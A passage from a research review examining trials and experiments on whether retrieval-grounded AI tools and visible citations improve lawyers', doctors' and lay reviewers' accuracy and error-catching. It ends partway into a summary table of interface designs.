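The hallucination counts favour grounding more, but they are small. If both tools were equally likely to produce a hallucination, 14 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 11 about 6% of the time. That calculation assumes the hallucinations were independent, so the evidence is weaker if one student submitted several. vLex announced that Vincent hallucinated "even less than upper-level law students", but that claim is based on three hallucinations against four, which is no real difference. The journal abstract's more modest conclusion, that Vincent "avoids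 introducing more hallucinations", is better supported.

The counts also don't show at which stage the improvement happened, because they cover the work students submitted after any checking they did. Vincent's drafts may have contained fewer inventions to begin with (a lower *p*), or its links may have helped students find and remove them (a higher *c*). vLex credits the tool's "transparency safeguards", but the trial did not test them separately.

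The accuracy gain with o1-preview on one assignment and the loss with Vincent on another could both be due to chance. The study compared each of the two tools with no AI on six assignments, which makes 12 comparisons on accuracy alone. Even if neither tool had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% significance threshold is about 46%, if the comparisons are independent.

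If o1-preview's gain is real, however, it is evidence for a form of grounding. The gain came on the complaint analysis. That assignment included the one document that mattered, and students could give it to o1-preview, so the "ungrounded" tool probably wrote from a source. Vincent also accepted uploaded documents but showed no comparable gain in accuracy, which suggests that accuracy depended on having both the right text and a model able to reason about it. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining a model like o1-preview with a legal library like Vincent's could yield even larger improvements. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

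Johnston draws a stronger conclusion from comparing the two law school trials. GPT-4 barely improved the students' work in 2023 and Vincent clearly improved it in 2024, which Johnston considers particularly strong evidence that RAG tools offer more than general models such as GPT-4. But o1-preview improved the work more than Vincent did without any retrieval, so something else can produce such gains, and a better model is the obvious candidate.

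The two trials also used different tasks, and their results conflict on which tasks benefit. In the first trial, GPT-4 produced a significant gain only on drafting a contract. In the second, a year later, the nondisclosure agreement was the only task that neither tool improved. According to the second trial's registry entry, any comparison with the first would be exploratory, which seems right.

All the participants were students, who may check a tool's output differently from lawyers with clients and professional licences. The tools have also changed. OpenAI has replaced o1-preview, general assistants now usually search the web, and legal products increasingly combine retrieval with reasoning models. The figures of 3 and 11 therefore describe two products as they were in 2024 and may not hold for current versions.

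Clio's marketing claims more than the trial found. It says that AI, used responsibly, can "compress hours of work into minutes" without introducing new errors. In the first working paper, Vincent reduced the time spent on five assignments by 14% to 37%, so a two-hour job would still take at least an hour and a quarter. Vincent added no hallucinations, but accuracy fell on one assignment.

### A trial with doctors, still without results

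The PRECISE trial addresses nearly the same question in medicine. Montefiore Medical Center in New York randomly assigned internal medicine doctors to use either OpenEvidence, which retrieves medical literature, or GPT-4. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines* describes the trial's design. Residents and fully qualified physicians each attend one 90-minute Zoom session and work through anonymized cases from real patients. Blinded graders then score their answers on diagnosis and treatment using a validated rubric.

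In some ways this would be a better test than the law school trial. The participants are practising doctors, and each uses only one tool, so what they learn from one can't carry over to the other. But the trial has no group without AI, so it could show that one tool led to better answers than the other even if both made the doctors' answers worse than they would have been without AI.

The trial ran from July 3 to December 30, 2025. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public, and copies of its registry record disagree about its size:

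| Copy of the registry record | Status | Enrolment | Grounded tool named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.Veeva | Enrolling | 56 (estimated) | OpenEvidence |
| Clinical Trials Finder | Recruiting | 26 | Clinical Key AI |
| AI Analytics, updated April 2026 | Completed | 27 (actual) | OpenEvidence |
| Tundra Space, updated August 2026 | Completed | 41 | OpenEvidence |

The most recent copy of *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, from Tundra Space, also lists a second site, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The figure of 27 in AI Analytics' copy may therefore leave out doctors at that site, though neither record explains the change. The title of Clinical Trials Finder's copy names a different tool, which is harder to explain. The investigators may have changed products or edited the record, and any published results will need to identify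 the product the doctors used.

If 41 is the correct number of doctors, each group had about 20, and the trial would have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the average doctor in the better group would outscore roughly four in five doctors in the other. The planned 56 doctors would have lowered the threshold to about 0.75 standard deviations. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore not rule out an effect large enough to matter in practice.

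It is also unclear whether the comparison group's tool was ungrounded. The registry lists it as GPT-4 in some places and ChatGPT in others, and does not mention web search. ChatGPT searched the web by default in the Vals AI tests in July 2025, the month PRECISE began. Unless the investigators turned search off or used a version without it, they may have compared a medical search tool with a general one.

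### Doctors who chose their own tools

A larger medical trial comes close to making this comparison. In the randomized part of *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues had 101 general physicians write management plans for the benchmark's core cases. Each physician completed six cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources but no AI, a chat window with GPT-5.4, or anything they liked, including general chatbots and clinical AI products.

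The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. Errors of omission and commission both lowered the scores, and more harmful errors lowered them more. This is good evidence that access to AI improved the plans, but it doesn't show whether grounded tools improved them more than ungrounded ones, because the third condition mixed the two and some physicians used no AI even when they could.

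Wu and colleagues looked at the individual tools used in the third condition and found that only some were associated with better plans. But they made this comparison after the fact, and the physicians had picked the tools themselves. A doctor who subscribes to a clinical AI product may be more careful, or more experienced with AI, than one who doesn't. The trial would have come much closer to a direct test of grounding if it had randomly assigned half of the physicians in that condition to a clinical RAG tool and half to a chatbot without search.

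Physicians in the conventional condition could still consult ordinary medical references, so the trial compared AI help with a doctor's normal research. That is a harder standard to beat than a doctor working from memory. The law school trial seems to have set a similar standard, since students without AI still had to do legal research.

In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, one radiologist with seven years of experience answered 104 questions unaided and got 53 (51%) right. The radiologist then answered them again with material that an AI system had retrieved from the reference site Radiopaedia, and got 71 (68%) right. This is at best a rough indication that the retrieved material helped, because the only participant had already seen every question.

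Still, the retrieved passages seem to have helped even without a draft answer. Some of the benefit of a grounded tool may come from finding the right page for the reader, whatever the model writes about it. A trial could measure this by comparing three groups: one given grounded drafts, one given ungrounded drafts, and one given only the retrieved sources.

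## Do visible sources help people notice that an answer is wrong?

Visible sources help people notice wrong answers somewhat, but mainly when people read them, and most people don't. Links also make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never open them, and reading a source can make someone more confident in a wrong answer.

The law school trial could not show whether its grounded tool produced better drafts or helped students correct them. Some experiments separate these two effects by setting the AI's answers in advance and varying only what appears beside them.

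A reader can treat a source as evidence or as a sign that an answer is reliable. If the Georgia adviser opens the manual, finds that the agency accepts her client's word on mileage, and deletes the draft's demand for a log, she has used the manual as evidence. If she only notices the link to the manual and assumes the answer is sound, she has used it as a sign of reliability. What she reads in the manual can count for or against the draft. An unopened link does little to help her tell a right answer from a wrong one, because it usually looks much the same beside either.

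### The same answer with and without sources

The most informative experiment is by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They recruited 308 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared.

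The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether three clickable sources followed it. Each participant saw all eight combinations once (a 2×2×2 design). The researchers didn't tell participants that Theta would be wrong half the time. The questions were about obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, fewer than half of the people asked in a pilot had known the answer. Participants could open Theta's links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches.

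| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Because each question had only two possible answers, the last column is in effect a catch rate, and the middle column is 100% minus the spoil rate. Adding sources to a bare answer raised the catch rate from 21.8% to 31.8% and lowered the spoil rate from 32.8% to 26.6%, though the drop in the spoil rate could be due to chance. Reviewers need sources to affect their agreement with right and wrong answers differently, and the two effects did differ significantly.

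The two rows with explanations matter more for professional drafts because a draft, like an explanation, is prose that may or may not include links. In those rows, the catch rate was only six points higher with sources (23.1%) than without (17.2%), and the spoil rate barely changed. Taken alone, a six-point difference among 308 people could be chance, although Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of sources depended on whether people also saw an explanation. Even with both sources and an explanation, people accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

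The catch rates are low partly because the researchers picked facts that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. People agreed with 78.2% of the bare wrong answers and only 67.2% of the bare right ones. The differences between the rows are therefore a better guide to other tasks than the percentages themselves.

### Why people did best without an explanation

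Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct, so participants who saw them read a fluent argument for the wrong answer. Participants who saw only "no" and three links had no such argument to persuade them.

An explanation may also make the links seem less necessary. When Theta was wrong, people opened a source 27.9% of the time without an explanation and 22.1% of the time with one. Across all answers, right and wrong, the difference was smaller and only marginally significant, so this is probably a minor reason.

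Explanations did help when they visibly contradicted themselves, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. Some readers evidently check the text in front of them, at least when the arithmetic is this simple.

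People did best on Theta's right answers when they had both an explanation and sources, and a useful tool is right most of the time, so these results don't imply that an AI tool should give only answers and links. Based on the figures in the table, sources alone lead to more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong on more than about 43% of questions. In professional work, leaving out the explanation is rarely an option, since it is often what the client needs.

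### Few people opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one whenever sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources.

People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may come from differences between people who click and people who don't. If we ignore this, a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a source. The rest came from cases in which people had links but didn't open them. This second part may be due to chance, or seeing the web addresses may have been enough to make people reconsider. We see no sign here that unopened links led people to accept more wrong answers.

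When Theta was wrong, 63% of the people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, even though the researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and generally accurate.

People also rarely check sources outside trivia. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and were mostly satisfied.

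Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud over a video call while answering questions with ChatGPT. These participants opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with about 26% in the online experiment. People may check more when somebody is watching, so trials that record reviewers' screens may overstate how often people normally check.

### What citations do for people who don't read them

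Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations as a sign of reliability. Their 303 participants, also from Prolific, each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some people saw valid citations, meaning ones from a web search on the chatbot's answer, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

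Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that citations added 0.39 points, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The paper's abstract describes the increase in trust as "a result that held true even when the citations were random". The estimates support a weaker claim, because they put random citations only 0.13 points ahead of no citations, which could easily be chance.

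People trusted answers less when they checked the citations, which meant moving the mouse over one to see its web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Sceptical people may check more, or strange addresses may have lowered people's trust, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. When people checked a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. But their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall, so they seem to have treated an irrelevant citation as a fault in that answer rather than in the chatbot.

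A much larger experiment gives stronger evidence that worthless citations can increase people's trust in an answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw reference links and others saw the same kind of answer without them. Links increased both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant on three of the nine subjects.

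The two experiments had different results on whether bad citations influence readers less than good ones. One plausible reason is that the bad citations were easier to spot in one experiment than in the other. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, readers could tell that a link was about somebody else's question as soon as they saw its address. An invented reference on the right subject is harder to recognize, and a misgrounded claim in a legal or medical draft is more like that kind of reference.

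Both experiments measured trust, but people can report more trust without accepting more errors. For example, when Theta gave a bare wrong answer, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, but also made that answer right more often. Most final answers were still wrong, so many people ended up both mistaken and more confident. In professional work, this could matter later if, for instance, a confident adviser is less likely to ask a colleague.

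First impressions of this kind may not last. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some with sources or a statement of the AI's confidence. These additions had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answers were, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. An adviser rarely gets that feedback before she sends an answer, and often never gets it, so at work the first impression may last. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whatever accompanied them, which suggests that people are harder to reassure when more is at stake.

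### What happens when people do read

Researchers can test how sources work as evidence only if participants look at them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, came close to ensuring this by excluding responses from people who had mostly ignored the supporting material.

The 162 participants, US adults from Prolific, checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a model write these to be plausible but false, such as Alberta for a study done in Scotland. One group could consult the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third read a model's explanation of the answer.

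| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Wrong answers spotted (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

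The last two rows can be calculated from the first two and the 30% error rate. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. People who read the model's explanation missed more than half of the errors but rarely rejected a right answer, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the other groups. People with passages did roughly as well as people with the whole article and took less time, though they were somewhat too suspicious.

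With a more accurate AI, the overall score would be even more misleading. If people kept the same habits and fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong, the group with explanations would still miss most errors but score higher than the group with the full article.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although its explanations of wrong answers sometimes included objections to them. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, and gave this group no way to see the article, whereas a typical grounded draft has links. Still, people in both this experiment and the one with Theta were worse at spotting errors when they had a model's argument for the answer, and drafts contain a lot of such argument.

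The passages also had a weakness for checking longer drafts. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy did not depend on which material people had. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything that a summary is based on. Putting the relevant passage beside each claim to encourage checking would have the same problem.

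### Reading a source can also confirm a mistake

Doctors who read citations sometimes gave up a right answer because of them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered unaided. They then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that uses retrieval, and judged whether each cited source supported that answer before they could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

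Those totals depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported CORA:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

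Relying on apparent support was generally sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated its sources found at least one supportive, and on 65.8% of the others. But it also led doctors to lose 15 of the 23 right answers in the lower left cell. They had looked at the sources in those cases, but either the sources were misleading or the doctors misread them.

This evidence is only correlational because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. A doctor already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the overall improvement may have come from the answers alone.

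People can also find misleading support for themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 UK freelancers to evaluate GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read the AI's answer, updated their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate.

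After this research, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, but their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Half of them also had a list of AI-generated questions to guide their research, which brought no overall benefit. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also scored 73%, though that group is too small to support firm conclusions.

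Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The Georgia adviser could easily look up the mileage rate, find that 72.5 cents is right, and become more confident in a draft that still omits the $161 deduction. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where the easiest material to find online is misleading. In that case, a fair-minded reader would have been misled too.

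### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers in one experiment, while worthless links increased trust in answers in another. These results are compatible. Much of the benefit in the first experiment came from people who opened the links, and those pages tended to be accurate, so they could contradict Theta's wrong answers. In the second, links made answers seem more credible whether or not they led to anything useful.

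Whether reading the sources helps depends on where the error lies. If the model has misread a good source, a careful reader can discover it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traced 761,495 citations from ten models that search before answering and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. A reviewer who opened those links would have a real chance of catching the problem, but one who only saw them might be reassured by a link to a page that doesn't say what the draft claims.

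If the source is wrong or out of date, reading it makes a wrong answer more convincing. A lawyer who carefully read the old abortion case that Lexis+ AI cited would have found support for an answer that was no longer true. Seo and colleagues also found that 27.1% of citations came from sources unsuited to the subject, and quoting those sources accurately may likewise only make a bad answer more convincing.

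### How far this resembles editing a professional draft

| Study | Who took part | Task | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults online | Answering trivia questions | Accuracy, agreement with the AI |
| Ding and colleagues | 303 people online | Rating answers to their own questions | Trust |
| Li and Aral | 4,927 US adults | Rating AI search results | Trust, willingness to share |
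| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 people | Judging chatbot answers | Perceived accuracy, trust |
| Irons and colleagues | 162 US adults online | Marking extracted facts right or wrong | Accuracy, acceptance |
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 UK freelancers | Researching specialist questions | Accuracy, confidence |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Answering exam questions, then revising | Accuracy, changes of answer |

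Only the dermatologists were working in their own profession, and even they chose from a list of options. Marking extracted facts is probably the closest task to reviewing a draft, since people compared a series of separate claims with a source. But nobody in that experiment had to write a correction, which is harder than noticing an error.

A set question also directs attention to a single claim. A two-page draft might contain thirty, most of them right, and the reviewer has to choose which to check. The low rates of clicking may therefore overstate how often reviewers would check sources in long drafts with many links. But professionals may know where such drafts tend to go wrong, and they have a reason to be careful because a mistake could harm a client or put their licence at risk. Still, expertise doesn't reliably protect against errors, as the Los Angeles caseworkers' results with wrong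 suggestions showed.

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be in a tool people kept using. Theta was wrong half the time, and GPT-4 a quarter of the time. If the first twenty links all support the draft, a reviewer has good reason to open fewer of the next twenty, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve.

Finally, nearly all the errors these researchers introduced were errors of commission, such as a wrong choice, a false location or an invented finding. None of the experiments tested whether a source helps a reader notice that an otherwise correct draft leaves out something necessary, though omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM medical benchmark. A reader who sees only a short passage seems unlikely to notice an omission if that passage was chosen to match what the draft already says.

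## Which ways of presenting sources and reviewing drafts lead to real checking?

In two experiments, marking the statements most likely to be wrong helped people correct them. Researchers have not shown the same benefit from giving more detailed citations, marking quotations as verified, or making people read the source before the draft. The benefit in both experiments also depended on most of the marks being on real errors, which a working product can't guarantee.

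Showing sources has only a modest effect because few people open them, so designers have tried to make checking easier, more prominent or harder to skip. Their studies mostly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. None tests whether people produce better answers from grounded drafts than from ungrounded ones. The studies also define success differently. A design may change how much people trust a tool, how often they look at sources, or how accurate their final text is, without changing the other two.

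### How closely the draft follows its source

A grounded draft can quote its source, reword it, condense it or add to it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared seven systems' answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from plain lists of extracts to free prose. Thirty-one crowd workers rated how useful the answers seemed. The researchers also timed the workers as they decided whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

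One question asked for an explanation, suitable for a third-grader, of how the Episcopal Church is organised. GPT-4 first answered in quotations and then rewrote them more and more freely:

| Version | How it describes the church's governing body |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "governed by a bicameral General Convention, which meets every three years" |
| Paraphrase | "led by a big meeting called the General Convention that happens every three years" |
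| Condensed | "leaders called bishops and other members who meet every three years" |

A reader can check the quotation by searching the page for the exact words and reading enough around them to see whether the context fits. The paraphrase is easier for a child to follow, but checking it means finding the matching sentence and deciding whether "a big meeting" fairly describes a body with two chambers. The condensed version takes more work to check because it combines two sentences from the sources. It cites only the one about the meetings, which doesn't mention bishops.

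Across all the questions, rewording the quotations made each sentence take people over 40% longer to check. The paraphrased answers were about as long as the quoted ones, so checking a whole answer probably took longer too. Condensed answers averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted ones, which should offset some of the extra time per sentence.

In one system, GPT-4 wrote from memory and software then looked for passages to cite. Readers could easily mistake such an ungrounded draft for a grounded one. The system's sentences were among the slowest to check, taking about three times as long as quotations, and the citations fully supported only 43% of them. That share rose to about 76% when GPT-4 started from quotations but could add to them freely, and to about 90% when it kept to quotations. The comparison is useful because the same model wrote both with and without sources, but it measures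 how well the citations supported the sentences, not whether the answers were true.

People still preferred the freer answers, and found free prose as much as 200% more useful than bare extracts. Quotations often gave the facts without the conclusion. For example, when the question was whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer described both directors without stating that their countries differed. A draft made only of quotations might give the Georgia adviser the manual's lines on mileage and on the $161 deduction, but she would still have to work out what they mean for her client. As a compromise, Nava's benefits chatbot puts exact quotations under an answer in ordinary prose. The reader can find the source quickly but must still judge whether the prose matches it.

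Even an exact quotation can mislead. In an answer about the right to property in India, the system quoted a statement as fact from an online exam exercise that asked students to judge whether the statement was correct. Such cases were rare, at 3 of 1,383 citations in the quoted answers.

The researchers paid the crowd workers to check every sentence, so the study shows that quotation makes checking quicker but not that it leads people to check more. Polished text may even lead people to check less. According to The Decoder's article on the *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic analysed almost 10,000 conversations with its model Claude and found that fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when the conversation produced something like a document or a small app. The difference is small and is only a correlation, and people may check a finished document after they leave the chat.

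### Evidence for every claim

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed display on 26 researchers at NASA. PaperTrail uses a language model to split a chatbot's answers and the source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim in the paper and its evidence. Red cards list relevant source claims that the answer left out, so the display is meant to expose omissions as well as unsupported statements.

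Each researcher edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars missions. They could ask a chatbot questions about the papers as they worked. They had PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other. The ordinary citations opened the source text behind a sentence.

With PaperTrail, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Average clicks rose from 8.3 to 12.5, but they varied so much between people that the rise could be due to chance. Despite trusting the model less, people kept about as much of its text, as far as the study could detect. On a scale where 1 means the draft's wording was unchanged, the final texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations.

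That doesn't prove the final texts were equally accurate, because the study did not measure accuracy. The amount of editing doesn't show whether a draft became more accurate, since correcting one false number changes almost none of the text, and someone can rewrite every sentence and leave that number in place.

Practical problems may also have hidden a benefit. Participants had a target of 20 minutes per draft, and the chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer each new question. More than half mentioned time pressure, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the ordinary display. PaperTrail also attached its evidence to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft. To check a sentence in the draft, participants had to ask the chatbot about it, read the evidence and then go back to make the correction. A version that worked directly on the draft might do better.

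Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded data from another 12 people who finished the study, in some cases because the participants had rushed through without using the interface. Excluding them makes sense for testing a display, but at work their drafts would still be sent out.

### Marks that readers can take in at a glance

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, asked 26 creative professionals, including journalists and documentary makers, to develop story ideas about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. The assistant had two versions, both with numbered citations that opened the source. In one version, software also compared each quotation with the documents and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one or red for a weak one. Clicking the underlined words opened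 the document at that passage.

The coloured underlines raised trust from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. People also hovered over citations about six times as often, an average of 21.4 times each compared with 3.5. But about 95% of those hovers were over the underlines, which the other version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell to about 1.2 per person. Some of the hovers over underlines may not have been checking, since a cursor can easily drift across an underlined sentence.

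Opening a source is better evidence of checking. On average, people opened 2.6 sources with the underlines and 1.8 without. This difference could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists source views among the gains. Only views shorter than 30 seconds rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person.

The colours seem to have directed people's attention. Among people who used both kinds of citation, yellow and red underlines received an average of 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for green ones. But the study didn't measure whether people then rejected the bad quotations or produced more accurate scripts.

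PaperTrail's display lowered trust, while the one in the storytelling study raised it. A likely reason is that PaperTrail showed omissions in red cards, while about 94% of the quotations in the storytelling study were underlined in green. Neither study measured whether people trusted correct statements more than incorrect ones.

### Colours that point to likely errors

Some designers deliberately slow people down, an approach often called friction. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used either a search engine or GPT-3.5, which had no sources. Those using GPT-3.5 took about half as long per task and did just as well on easy comparisons. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 47% of them chose correctly, compared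 with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer queried either car again.

In the second experiment, 120 people used GPT-3, again without sources, and some saw its numbers in colour. Red marked numbers the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and green marked those with a higher probability. On a comparison where the model's first answer was often wrong, accuracy was 26% without colours, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so the colours didn't noticeably make people reject good answers.

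The gain came mostly from people asking the model again. Among those who began this comparison by asking for the full answer, 15 of the 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 without colours. The extra questions took some time.

The experiment made it easy for checking to succeed. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the hard comparison, so people could easily correct the mistake by asking a second question. They also set up the task so that the model would have low confidence in its error. Real models can give wrong answers with high confidence, or repeat the same mistake when someone asks again. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw colours still chose the wrong car.

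A field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture came closer to professional editing. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the results. The participants, 140 of the firm's research professionals (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*), had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using text from ChatGPT and any sources they liked.

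One group saw the text without highlights. Another saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things the prompt mentioned but the text left out. The last group saw both, plus purple highlights on text that was probably correct.

| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and probably correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
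| Extra time compared with no highlights | – | No significant increase | 43% and 61% on the two summaries |

People without highlights also missed 31% more errors on one summary and 10% more on the other. These are relative figures, so they don't show what share of the errors people caught. The article doesn't report how much longer the middle group took, and with fewer than 50 people in a group, a moderate delay could be statistically insignificant.

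The result on omissions is valuable because reviewers find omissions hard to see. But the blue list covered only things mentioned in the prompt. The Georgia adviser asked whether her client's driving affects her benefits, and a tool that compares the draft with that question would not look for a standard deduction. To find the $161, it would have to compare the draft with the manual, as PaperTrail is meant to do with papers.

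The highlights were also made partly by people, because the tool was still hypothetical. Accenture has an interest in the idea, since it developed the prototype and Chakraborty is its chief responsible AI officer.

Participants who saw highlights were no more likely to say they had become more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, as saying this suggests overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the highlights showed people the errors without teaching them to find errors themselves. If so, reviewers would be poorly prepared to catch errors the tool missed.

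### Making people read or write first

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested friction on grounded drafts. They asked 34 employees of a large company to edit AI replies to questions about benefits, leave and travel, with the relevant policy document next to each draft. The edited replies were meant to be training data for a chatbot, but the task closely resembles the Georgia adviser's. Each person edited eight replies, and half of the drafts contained hallucinations, here meaning plausible answers that the document didn't support.

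Each person had one of three features, which was switched on for half of the replies:

- Some wrote their own answer before they could see the AI's.
- Some read the document before they saw the question and the draft.
- Some saw highlights on the sentences in the document that most resembled the draft.

People were good at telling sound drafts from hallucinated ones. They used some of the AI's text in 92% of their replies when the draft was sound, but in only 13% when it was hallucinated. Their replies were still worse when the draft was hallucinated, averaging 4.34 on a six-question quality checklist, compared with 5.77 when it was sound. None of the features significantly reduced that gap, but with only about 11 people per feature, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

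Part of the gap may exist because a person who rejects a draft must then write a correct answer. The questions may also explain some of it, because the same four always came with the hallucinated drafts and may have been harder. For one about maternity leave, the right reply was that the agent didn't know and the employee should ask a manager.

Some people noticed a problem without fixing it. One draft said employees could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel stay. One person kept that sentence and added the correct rule, which calls for a personal card, so the final reply contradicted itself. Writing an answer before seeing the AI's didn't always keep people from adopting its errors either. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's hallucinated answer and submitted a version of it.

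Several people complained that the highlights marked irrelevant passages. The method makes this likely, because the software looks for sentences that resemble the draft. When the draft is wrong, the software tends to highlight the passages most similar to the mistake, but the reader needs the passage that contradicts it.

### Which designs improved the final answer?

| Design | Effect on trust | Effect on checking | Effect on the final answer or text |
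|---|---|---|---|
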